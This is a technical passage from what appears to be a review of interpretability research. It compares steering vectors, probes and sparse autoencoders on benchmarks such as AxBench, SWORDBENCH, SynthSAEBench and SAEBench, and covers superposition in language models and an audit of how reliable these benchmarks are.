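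In the grammar sentences of Mueller and colleagues, a moderate correlation of 0.5 between science and positive sentiment means that 74% of science sentences are positive, compared with 20% of the others. A difference of means for science computed on those sentences would therefore contain positive sentiment at 54% of its full strength.

### A good detector can steer badly

Training a classifier does not avoid the problem, even though a classifier can learn to ignore a correlated attribute. In the earlier example, with French at (1, 0) and positive sentiment at (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.8, −0.6) detects French perfectly in this layer because its dot product is 0.8 with French and zero with sentiment.

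Adding this vector to an activation is another matter. Written in terms of the two features,

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

so steering with it adds French and removes cheerfulness. A detector has to avoid the other features' directions, while a steering vector has to lie along its own feature's direction. The two coincide only when the feature directions are perpendicular.

Sparse autoencoders have an advantage here in principle, since each latent has one vector for reading (its encoder row) and another for writing (its decoder direction). The recovery tests tried to determine whether the decoder direction is the right one.

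### Noise from a finite sample

Even with no real correlation, some features will appear slightly more often in a finite set of positive examples than in the negative ones, or the reverse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* studies this problem with the synthetic generator introduced earlier. The activations have 512 to 5,120 dimensions, with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions and 20 to 120 active background features. For each setting, the researchers drew 400 pairs of positive and negative examples and computed the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

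They wanted to know whether someone without access to the true direction could tell a good estimate from a bad one. Their best indicator was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / T

where T is the total variance of the activations within the positive group plus that within the negative group. Over 6,000 runs, its rank correlation with the cosine was 0.91. Its rank correlation with the number of active background features was −0.33, and with the largest overlap between features it was −0.01.

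A short calculation explains most of this. If the true gap between the groups is Δ units of the target feature, the difference of means has a signal of squared length Δ² and random noise of squared length about T/n, where n is the number of pairs. The squared cosine with the true direction is then about

Δ² / (Δ² + T/n) = 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With n fixed at 400, the cosine depends almost entirely on the ratio, so the strong correlation is nearly a consequence of the design. Estimation can also be hard, since the formula gives a cosine of only about 0.45 with 40 active background features and a gap of 0.8.

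The relationship also holds fairly well in language models, where it is not built in. Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. Steerability here means the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one.

A vector can have a high ratio and still contain other attributes. The synthetic test drew background features in the same way for positive and negative examples, so no background feature was systematically more common in one group. But in the earlier collection, where all French texts were cheerful, the difference of means was (1.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). This contamination raises the squared length, which is the signal in the ratio, from 1 to 3.2, while the cosine with French falls to 0.89. Steerability would not detect the problem either, because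 it measures only the intended effect.

### Four attributes in two language models

Mueller and colleagues used their grammar sentences, labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, to compare how well latents identify an attribute with how well they steer it without changing others. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and varied the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment from 0 to 1.

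The identification score was the average correlation between each attribute value and the latent that matched it best, measured on a separate set of sentences in which the attributes were uncorrelated. This is a looser version of the MCC, because one latent may be matched to two attributes. Supervised probes scored much higher than any autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on the grammar sentences did about as well as public ones trained on large collections of ordinary text. The probes got worse only after the correlation between attributes in the training data passed 0.5.

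A second set of scores measured how attributes and latents correspond. Disentanglement is high if each latent helps to predict only one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute needs only one latent. Every type of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement but low on completeness, because each attribute was spread over many latents. Probes restricted to a small number of latents improved as that number rose to about ten, and with standard ReLU autoencoders they were still improving at 50.

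These results suggest that steering with one latent would change an attribute only weakly but leave the others unchanged, since the latent represents only part of that attribute and none of the others. To test this, Mueller and colleagues trained a probe on the model's last layer and used its gradient to estimate how much each latent in an earlier layer contributed to the probe's output. They chose latents by this estimate rather than by how well they detected an attribute, because Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that respond to a concept in the input generally differ from those that control it in the output. They then set the latent with the largest average contribution to five times its maximum value in the training data.

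Let E(i→j) be the size of the change in attribute j when the experimenter steers with the latent for attribute i, measured as a change in the log-probability that a last-layer probe assigns. The two scores are

independence of attribute i = E(i→i) / Σⱼ E(j→i)

selectivity of latent i = E(i→i) / Σⱼ E(i→j)

Independence is high if an attribute changes only when its own latent is steered. Selectivity is high if steering a latent changes only that latent's attribute. The sums in these scores leave out other values of the same attribute, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative.

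| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

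Sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between the activations of two sentences. Average independence ranged from 0.21 to 0.42 and average selectivity from 0.25 to 0.62, so steering with one latent usually changed several attributes. A few latents did much better, and the best reached a selectivity of 2.74.

The selectivity scores look worse than they are because each denominator is a sum of side effects. For the science latent, the sum covers seven values: two of voice, two of tense and three of sentiment. If steering moved all of them as much as science, selectivity would be 1/7, or 0.14. At 0.30, the average side effect is a little under half the size of the intended effect. A shift in tense also counts twice, once for past and once for present.

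Increasing the correlation in the autoencoder's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 left most scores about the same and raised some. The contamination derived above should have made steering worse as correlation rose, so it cannot be the main cause of these side effects. They may instead come from overlap between directions, or from the rest of the network, which may compute one attribute from another. For example, a model that has learned that fantasy stories usually use the past tense could change the tense even if steering directly altered only the fantasy attribute. That change would count as a failure of the latent under the selectivity score.

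The steering strength may also contribute. Setting a latent to five times its maximum can produce activations unlike any in the probes' training data, and Mueller and colleagues checked the probes' accuracy only on ordinary activations.

In one example, Gemma-2-2B continued "Once upon a time" with an anecdote about buying pencils for the children. When the science latent of a TopK autoencoder was turned up, the model instead began a story about a little girl with a congenital heart condition. The subject moved towards science, but the mood and characters also changed.

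### Why joint effects add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. They predicted the joint effect on an attribute by adding the two separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and level of correlation.

They interpret this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces, which they call disjointness. They stress that disjointness does not imply independence. For example, a science latent can raise positive sentiment by a fixed amount, regardless of how the sentiment latent is changed.

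Additive effects are only limited evidence that two latents use separate subspaces. Setting two latents adds two vectors to the activation. If the rest of the network responds roughly linearly to changes of that size, the effects will add up even when the vectors overlap heavily or are identical. Additivity is therefore better evidence about the network's response than about the directions. It is still informative because the later layers are nonlinear and the interventions were strong, so the effects could have failed to add up.

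Additivity could also help remove side effects. Suppose the science vector raises the science score by 4 and the positive score by 1, while the sentiment vector raises the positive score by 5 and the science score by 0.5. If effects also scale with strength, adding the science vector and subtracting a fifth of the sentiment vector raises the science score by 3.9 and leaves the positive score unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not try such corrections, and the method could cancel only measured side effects.

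The study covers only four attributes, so steering a latent without changing voice, tense or sentiment could still change politeness, length or factual accuracy. Mueller and colleagues chose a small set so that every sentence would have perfect labels.

### Learning from labels

If unsupervised latents steer several attributes at once, one alternative is to train with the attribute labels. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary for the name-completion task on GPT-2 small described earlier. The task's attributes are the two names in the sentence and their order. For each value of an attribute, the dictionary has one vector, such as the average activation over prompts with that value minus the overall average. To change a name, they subtracted the old name's vector and added the new name's. These edits controlled the model better than edits with sparse autoencoder latents, although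 those latents were interpretable.

The averages worked even though they are closely related to the difference of means. This is probably because the experimenters wrote the prompts and could vary names and order independently, which keeps the co-occurrence gaps near zero.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, combined labels with a sparse autoencoder. They trained GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies with six attributes, such as university, employer and birth city, and then trained an autoencoder on its activations in two stages. The first stage was ordinary unsupervised training. In the second, they reserved one latent, or slot, for each attribute next to 10,000 free latents, and added three terms to the loss:

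- a classification term that makes the right slot the most active one for each question
- a penalty on correlations between the slots and the free latents
- a term that rewards slots for helping to predict the answer

To test control, the model was asked about one attribute of a person while the slot direction for another was added. If the question is where someone went to college and the added direction is "major", the swap succeeds only if the model names that person's actual major. This is a demanding test because the added direction has to change the attribute without changing the person. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The abstract gives a higher figure of 94.8%. Three-quarters of the failures at strength 2 were answers of the right type, such as the wrong city for a question about a city.

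Removing one loss term at a time separated detection from control:

| Version | Right slot most active, new phrasings | Swap success at best strength |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91% | 85% |
| Without the correlation penalty | 69% | 5% |
| Without answer prediction | 17% | 72% |
| Without classification | 17% | 5% |

Chance is 17% in the first column. Even within one method, slots that detect attributes well may not steer them well, and vice versa. Without the correlation penalty, the slots still detected attributes fairly well but were useless for steering, presumably because the free latents carried the same information. Without answer prediction, detection fell to chance but steering still mostly worked, although it needed a strength of 100 instead of 2.

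Yang and colleagues also tested questions that chain two relations, such as the classmate of someone's mentor. On these questions, swaps succeeded about four times as often with the slots as with a standard autoencoder, and more often than with a linear probe. Yang and colleagues caution that the match between slots and attributes comes from the training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information. The method also requires a complete list of the attributes to control, with labels for each.

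### Learning from pairs

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in some attributes but not all, without labels for which ones differ. One example pairs a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Describing either frame takes five attributes, but only three differ. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the difference between the two texts' activations from as few changes as possible.

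Whatever the texts share cancels in the subtraction, so the method has to separate only the attributes that vary. Joshi and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers each varying attribute's direction, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- Activations are linear in the attributes.
- The directions of the varying attributes are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than dimensions.
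- For each attribute, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them cover changes in every other attribute.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The third condition rules out two attributes that always change together but allows correlation, so the method should tolerate even strongly correlated data. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, identification scores for sparse shift autoencoders stayed level until the correlation reached 1 and were the best of any unsupervised method. Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar worked on both papers.

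Steering results were less consistent. At a training correlation of 0.9, sparse shift autoencoders had by far the best selectivity on Pythia (0.62), but on Gemma their selectivity was 0.25, the same as a ReLU autoencoder's. The comparison is uneven because the sparse shift autoencoders were trained on the last layer and the others on a middle layer.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the true directions but not clean steering, because those directions may overlap. The second condition also excludes the case that makes superposition interesting, at least among the attributes that vary. Two random sentences from the grammar differ in their nouns and verbs as well as in the four labelled attributes, so the number of varying attributes may be large.

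### Five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods beyond small sets of attributes, testing 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Every supervised method received 144 labelled examples for each concept. The concepts came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder latents, so each had a latent with a matching label.

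AxBench scores detection by the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To test steering, it adds a vector to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

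| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the original results, from January 2025, prompting steered best. Among the methods that add a vector, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to prompting. It trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text that contains it.

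The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high, as expected from the French example. Detection is also an easy test here, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

The way Wu and colleagues built the examples probably made the difference of means perform worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote those without it. Authorship therefore had a co-occurrence gap of 1, and each vector included the whole difference in style between the two models along with the concept.

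Relevance and fluency are broad measures of side effects. With every method, they showed that the model got worse at following instructions as steering strength increased. But they would not detect whether steering towards one concept had also introduced another, as long as the answer stayed fluent and on topic.

### Removing attributes from images

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, looked for exactly such side effects, in vision models. They steer by removing an attribute, which means projecting its vector v, of length 1, out of the activation:

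h′ = h − (v·h)v

Removing an attribute should change nothing for an image that lacks it, so the experimenters measure collateral damage by the drop in a classifier's accuracy on such images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the classifier predicts whether a person is male, and the experimenters remove one of 39 other attributes, such as smiling or baldness.

With the vision model DINOv2, removing a difference-of-means vector lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on average. Removing the vector of a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin, lowered it by 0.02 points. The highest cosine between one attribute's vector and any other's averaged 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.17 for the SVM.

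Correlation between the attributes would explain this. In photographs, men are bald more often than women and wear lipstick less often, so the difference of means for baldness or lipstick contains part of the gender direction. Projecting out that difference therefore removes information that the classifier needs.

This result seems to contradict AxBench, where the difference of means beat the linear probe. The French example resolves most of the conflict. Projecting the detector (0.8, −0.6) out of a sentence with only positive sentiment changes nothing, because their dot product is zero, so the detector scores perfectly on the collateral damage measure. But projecting it out of a sentence with only French turns (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which removes French and adds positive sentiment at a strength of 0.6, though the original sentence had none.

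Testing steering on images that contain the attribute requires the same images without it. Zaigrajew and colleagues used images with text watermarks that mislead a classifier, and measured the fraction of the lost accuracy that was not recovered after they removed the watermark's vector. A score of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means no improvement. With the vision model SigLIP, the difference of means scored 0.11 and 0.19 on two combinations of watermark and image class, while the SVM scored 0.39 and 0.69. Collateral damage was close to zero for both methods.

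The difference of means was much cleaner here, which fits the derivation. Its training pairs showed the same image with and without the watermark, so no other attribute could be more common with the watermark than without it. On images corrupted by noise or blur, hardly any method recovered much accuracy, which suggests that removing a single direction was not enough.

Low collateral damage can therefore be misleading on its own. One of the autoencoder methods had the lowest damage on CelebA, 0.01, but each of its vectors had a cosine similarity of about 1.00 with the vector for some other attribute. Vectors that point in nearly the same direction can hardly isolate different attributes, even if they cause little damage.

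### Does choosing better latents help?

Sparse autoencoders' poor AxBench scores may reflect how the latents were chosen rather than the latents themselves. Automatic labelling describes a latent by the texts that activate it, and Wu and colleagues note that the labels tend to name individual words rather than broader ideas. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept, instead of by label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

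The latent that best detects an attribute may do little when someone turns it up. Arad and colleagues explain this by distinguishing input features, which are latents that respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which are latents that have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. A latent rarely scores high on both, so choosing the best detector tends to pick an input feature. They reported that discarding latents with a weak effect on the output improved steering with autoencoders two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods. An improvement of that size would lift the autoencoders' AxBench score from 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.50, above the difference of means and close to ReFT-r1, but still well below prompting.

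Selecting latents carefully also reduced collateral damage in the image tests. On CelebA, steering with a difference of means over all of an autoencoder's latents caused 16.2 points of collateral damage. Excluding some latents, including those active both with and without the attribute, reduced this to 3.7. Using only 16 latents chosen by a classifier reduced it to 0.4, but that method also builds its vector from the encoder's directions instead of the decoder's. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the same property that makes the SVM look harmless.

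A latent that strongly affects one attribute can also affect others. Mueller and colleagues chose latents by their estimated effect on the output rather than by how well they detected an attribute, and those latents still changed several attributes at once.

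## How well the synthetic picture matches trained language models

Elhage and colleagues knew the true features of their small networks. Language models don't come with a list of true features, and the closest substitute is the vocabulary. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation by a matrix called the language-model head, which has one row for each token. A vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens, while the activation has at most a few thousand dimensions. If each token counts as a feature and its row as the feature's direction, researchers know both the number of features and their directions.

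Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the output head to argue that superposition helps explain neural scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. They gave a small ReLU network like that of Elhage and colleagues up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, varied the number of dimensions, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones. With a reversed version that pushed every feature vector towards length 1, it represented nearly all the features.

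When the network drops features, its loss is roughly proportional to how often the dropped features occur. If frequency falls with rank as 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with the number of dimensions m as 1/m^(α−1). When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference instead. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m. In the experiments, the loss followed this pattern whether frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line, though it fell faster when the power law was very steep.

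Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. Shi and colleagues report that the loss in these models fell with width m as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), and that token frequencies fell roughly as 1/rank. Together, these results support strong superposition. With 50,000 tokens at those frequencies, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the loss from dropped tokens by only about 18%. The measured exponent implies that doubling the width reduces the part of the loss that follows the power law by 47%, close to the 50% expected from interference.

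This evidence is indirect. Wider language models usually also have more layers and parameters, so the exponent could have another cause. The vocabulary is also larger than the number of dimensions by design, so the rows have to overlap unless most of them are close to zero. The measurements show that models keep rare tokens, which is unsurprising because they must be able to output them. Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers train most sparse autoencoders and nobody knows what the features are.

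### Counting features per dimension

A direct test would find more properties in one intermediate layer than the layer has dimensions, and show that a single readout recovers them all. Existing measurements fall short of this in different ways.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied how early layers of Pythia language models detect compound words. Single neurons responded to a compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases tested, including those that shared one of its words. Superposition predicts this result, because the three neurons respond to different unrelated phrases and only the right compound activates all three. But the study did not try to show that features outnumber neurons, and the three neurons might detect simpler properties that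 the compound happens to combine.

Tests with labelled concepts cover too few concepts to require superposition. AxBench tested 500 concepts at each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and simple methods detected most of them well. But the model has 2,304 dimensions, so there were only about 0.2 concepts per dimension, and every concept could have its own direction perpendicular to all the others.

Sparse autoencoders give much larger numbers. One trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Neither number is a count of the model's features, because latents can split, merge or duplicate features. The Gemma Scope paper, which accompanied a large public collection of autoencoders for Gemma models, warns that finding 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

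Bereska and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for uneven use of latents when counting features. They calculate each latent's share of total activity and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Four equally active latents count as four features, while four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. This count still depends on which latents the autoencoder learned.

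Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, shows that the choice of measure matters. Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders reconstruct the activations of more robust image models better, and took this as a sign of less superposition. But Bereska and colleagues found that their feature count can rise as a network becomes more robust. Neither measure directly counts the features that a readout can recover.

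### What mixed neurons, circles and curves undermine

Lecomte and colleagues' result on incidental polysemanticity, described earlier, makes mixed neurons weaker evidence of a shortage of space, because neurons can also become mixed by accident. As a rough estimate, if a thousand features were each assigned at random to one of a thousand neurons, about 26% of the neurons would have two or more features and 37% would have none.

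The same problem applies to overlapping directions. Two features that land on the same neuron with opposite signs form an antipodal pair, and a ReLU can recover both if they are rarely active together. They would meet both conditions for superposition even if other neurons were unused, so showing that two directions overlap and remain recoverable would not prove that the layer had run out of dimensions. The scaling evidence avoids this objection because it concerns a matrix that certainly has more tokens than dimensions.

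Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles, which undermines another assumption, that each feature has a single direction. Counting latents to estimate the number of features depends on this assumption. Suppose a quantity moves around a circle in a plane, and an autoencoder can use only one latent at a time to represent it. With 32 latents spaced evenly around the circle, every point is within 5.6 degrees of some latent, which reproduces at least 99% of the activation's squared length. Dividing latents by dimensions would give 16 features per dimension, although the plane holds a single two-dimensional quantity, with no other features to interfere with it.

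A 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues on a counting task describes a similar case in a trained language model. The model represents a quantity along a curve in a few dimensions, so there is no single true direction for a latent to find. The autoencoder's latents instead break the curve into pieces.

These findings don't rule out superposition in language models. A circle or curve can share dimensions with other features, and accidental mixing can occur in a layer that also has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. No one knows how many of a model's features are circles or curves.

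### The lower-bound argument

Synthetic tests could still be useful even if they don't match language models exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is a lower-bound test. An autoencoder that fails on data built to match its assumptions should not be expected to succeed on a language model, where those assumptions hold at best approximately.

No sparse autoencoder recovered the benchmark's features perfectly, even though those features are linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. They use this result against a common defence of autoencoders that do badly on language models, which is that the models' features may not be linear.

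That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The benchmark shows that flaws in the autoencoders are enough to cause failure, but not that language models satisfy the hypothesis. The autoencoders could be flawed and the hypothesis could also be false for language models.

The lower-bound argument also depends on a language model being at least as difficult as the benchmark in every way that affects the method. In some ways it clearly is, since it may contain curved features, noise and structure that nobody has thought to simulate. But it could be easier in others, because its directions may carry information that random directions lack.

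Related words had related directions in the word-count networks of Prieto and colleagues, but feature directions in SynthSAEBench are unrelated to the hierarchy. A method that searches for specific features near general ones it has already found, or that uses "December" as evidence for "Christmas", assumes that related features have related directions. That assumption is false on the benchmark, so the method could fail there and still work on a language model.

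Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test any method that relies on the geometry of meaning. None of the five types of autoencoder they tested has a component designed to use this geometry, although their training might still benefit from it. The lower-bound argument is therefore fairly strong for these autoencoders and weak for methods that rely on the geometry.

A poor score can also come from poor training settings. Korznikov and colleagues got the lowest recovery from Matryoshka autoencoders on this benchmark, while the benchmark's designers got the highest. A failure on the benchmark is evidence against a method only if someone has seriously tried to tune it.

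### Which language-model results the benchmark reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the benchmark behaves like a language model. They list five earlier findings that reappear on the synthetic data:

- Matryoshka autoencoders get good quality scores despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but get poor quality scores.
- Latents detect concepts less accurately than logistic regression probes do.
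- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders perform about equally well.

Some of these findings would probably appear on almost any data. For example, allowing more latents to be active catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms, and a probe trained on labels should usually beat a latent trained without them. The findings about particular autoencoders are more informative, because synthetic data that didn't resemble a language model's activations could easily have produced a different ranking.

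But all five findings were known before the benchmark existed, and the designers adjusted some training settings to suit the synthetic data. A better test would use the benchmark to predict which of two new methods will do better on a language model, then check the prediction. Another would test whether Matching Pursuit exploits chance overlaps between directions in a language model, as it does on the benchmark, but nobody can yet confirm this because it would require knowing the model's true directions.

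### A billion features in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the benchmark's superposition with Gemma-2-2B's to show that it is realistic. They measure superposition by finding each feature's largest overlap with any other feature, then averaging over all features. For random directions, they can calculate the expected value without generating any directions. If F(x²) is the probability that two random directions overlap by at most x, the probability that a feature overlaps none of the other d − 1 features by more than x is F(x²)^(d−1). The mean of this distribution is the expected largest overlap.

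A bell curve gives nearly the same answer. Overlaps between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√m. Among 16,384 of them, the largest is typically about 4.15 standard deviations from zero, and 4.15/√768 is 0.15, the benchmark's value. (The designers also give a shortcut, √(ln d/m), but it is less accurate and produces 0.11.) The same calculation for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions gives:

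| Number of random directions | Typical largest overlap |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 |
| 1 trillion | 0.15 |

The calculation assumes a billion features and takes only the width from Gemma-2-2B. That many features would overlap roughly as much as those in the benchmark, but overlap changes so slowly with the number of features that a match is almost no evidence of how many the model has. If related features have similar directions in the model, as they do in the word-count networks, the largest overlaps could be much higher than for random directions.

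The largest overlap also doesn't fully measure difficulty, because all the active features together interfere with a reading. In the earlier example with the benchmark's dimensions, this interference had a standard deviation of √(34/768), or 0.21. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it would need about 102 active features to have the same interference. Researchers commonly train autoencoders on this model with L0 values between 50 and 160, so the benchmark's interference is plausible, but the model's own L0 is unknown.

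In the standard benchmark test, the autoencoder has one latent for every four features. If Gemma-2-2B had a billion features, an autoencoder with 65,000 latents would have one for every 15,000. A shortage of latents causes hedging when features are correlated, so an autoencoder could face a much harder problem in the language model even if the largest overlaps were the same in both cases. The difference in difficulty would depend on how often the features without latents are active.

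### Does the generator favour some autoencoders?

The generator's hierarchy fits Matryoshka autoencoders unusually well. Its trees have 128 roots, 512 features on the next level and 2,048 on the level after that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Matryoshka autoencoders with nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The smallest group therefore has one latent for each root, and the roots are the most common features. The larger groups match less closely because each includes all the smaller ones, while the trees have 640 features in their first two levels and 2,688 in their first three. Nobody knows where to place the group boundaries for a language model.

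Matryoshka autoencoders also led with the deeper hierarchy, but that version kept the 128 roots and placed 16,256 of the 16,384 features in trees. None of the other variations removed the hierarchy, so the results do not show whether Matryoshka autoencoders would still lead without it.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Bussmann and colleagues found that their Matryoshka design reduced absorption on a first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05, though it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. This suggests that the advantage on hierarchical features is real. But in networks trained on board games, where the board position provides known attributes, they found that Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other types. The design may help with only some kinds of structure.

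A wide spread in feature strengths also changed which type had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on real models.

### Checking the scores used on language models

Those tests also have problems. The most widely used collection, SAEBench, scores autoencoders on language models, where the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines six of SAEBench's scores. Three are versions of the probing, interpretability and editing tests described earlier, called sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL. A fourth, sae-probes, is a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and trains the classifiers more carefully.

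Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, a classifier trained to recognise doctors may rely on gender if all the doctors in its training examples are men and everyone else is a woman. The test switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced examples. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and an unbiased classifier would reach 90%, the score is 0.5 because the accuracy gap has closed by half.

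Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the target classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the score is the difference, 0.16. Both tests normally switch off ten latents, but researchers also report results for up to 500.

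### Noise and training

In his audit, David Chanin first checked whether a score stays the same when the autoencoder does not change. He scored one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. With five latents, sae-probes averaged 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 between two autoencoders would be enough to tell them apart reliably from one run of each. TPP with ten latents averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the difference would have to be about 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

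The second check was whether scores improve during training and can tell autoencoders apart. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens and scored each at 28 points along the way. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell during training. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders at the usual setting of ten latents. The other scores improved, so the autoencoders were probably not getting worse, which suggests that the falling scores were measuring something other than quality.

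A harder version compared four slightly different Matryoshka designs, each trained with three random seeds. The differences between designs were clearly larger than random variation on only seven of 34 measures. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one of RAVEL. On several other measures, including the one-latent version of sparse probing, a different design scored best with each seed. Many published improvements to sparse autoencoders are about as small as the differences between these designs, so in a single run the best score could easily have been due to chance.

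### Using synthetic ground truth to check the scores

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven levels of L0. He recreated three of the SAEBench tests with synthetic features in place of concepts. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. He then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the autoencoders' true quality, measured by MCC and F1.

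The audit treats the 4,096 most common features as covered by the autoencoders. Tasks about rarer features serve as a control, because a good score should not depend on features the autoencoder has not learned. The table shows correlations with MCC. Probing uses 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other tests use 10, 100 or 500.

| Score and features tested | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
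| Sparse probing, single covered features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, single uncovered features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, covered features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, uncovered features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, covered features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well. TPP had no relationship with MCC at its usual setting and was negatively correlated with F1 on covered features at every setting. It tracked MCC better on features that the autoencoders were not supposed to have learned. SCR worked at its usual setting, but the relationship reversed when more latents were switched off.

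The artificial perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. One possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder has a single latent for the unwanted feature, while the test switches off at least ten latents in this setting. The others may contain information that the classifier uses.

Because of these failures, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The case against TPP is strong, since it failed all three checks. SCR's usual setting passed the main synthetic comparison, so the case against SCR depends more on its decline during training and its sensitivity to settings.

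### Limits of the synthetic check

The synthetic check covers only three of the tests. SynthSAEBench can't be used for autointerp because it has no features that words can describe, or for RAVEL because it has no language model whose answers can change.

Even for the tests it covers, the results depend on the generator. Chanin repeated the comparison on three modified versions, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. SCR's correlation with MCC among trained autoencoders ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He attributes this to the changed data, but each version had only five trained autoencoders. Rank correlations between five pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance could explain much of the range. Sparse probing's control also failed on two of the three versions, where scores on uncovered features correlated with MCC at about 0.7.

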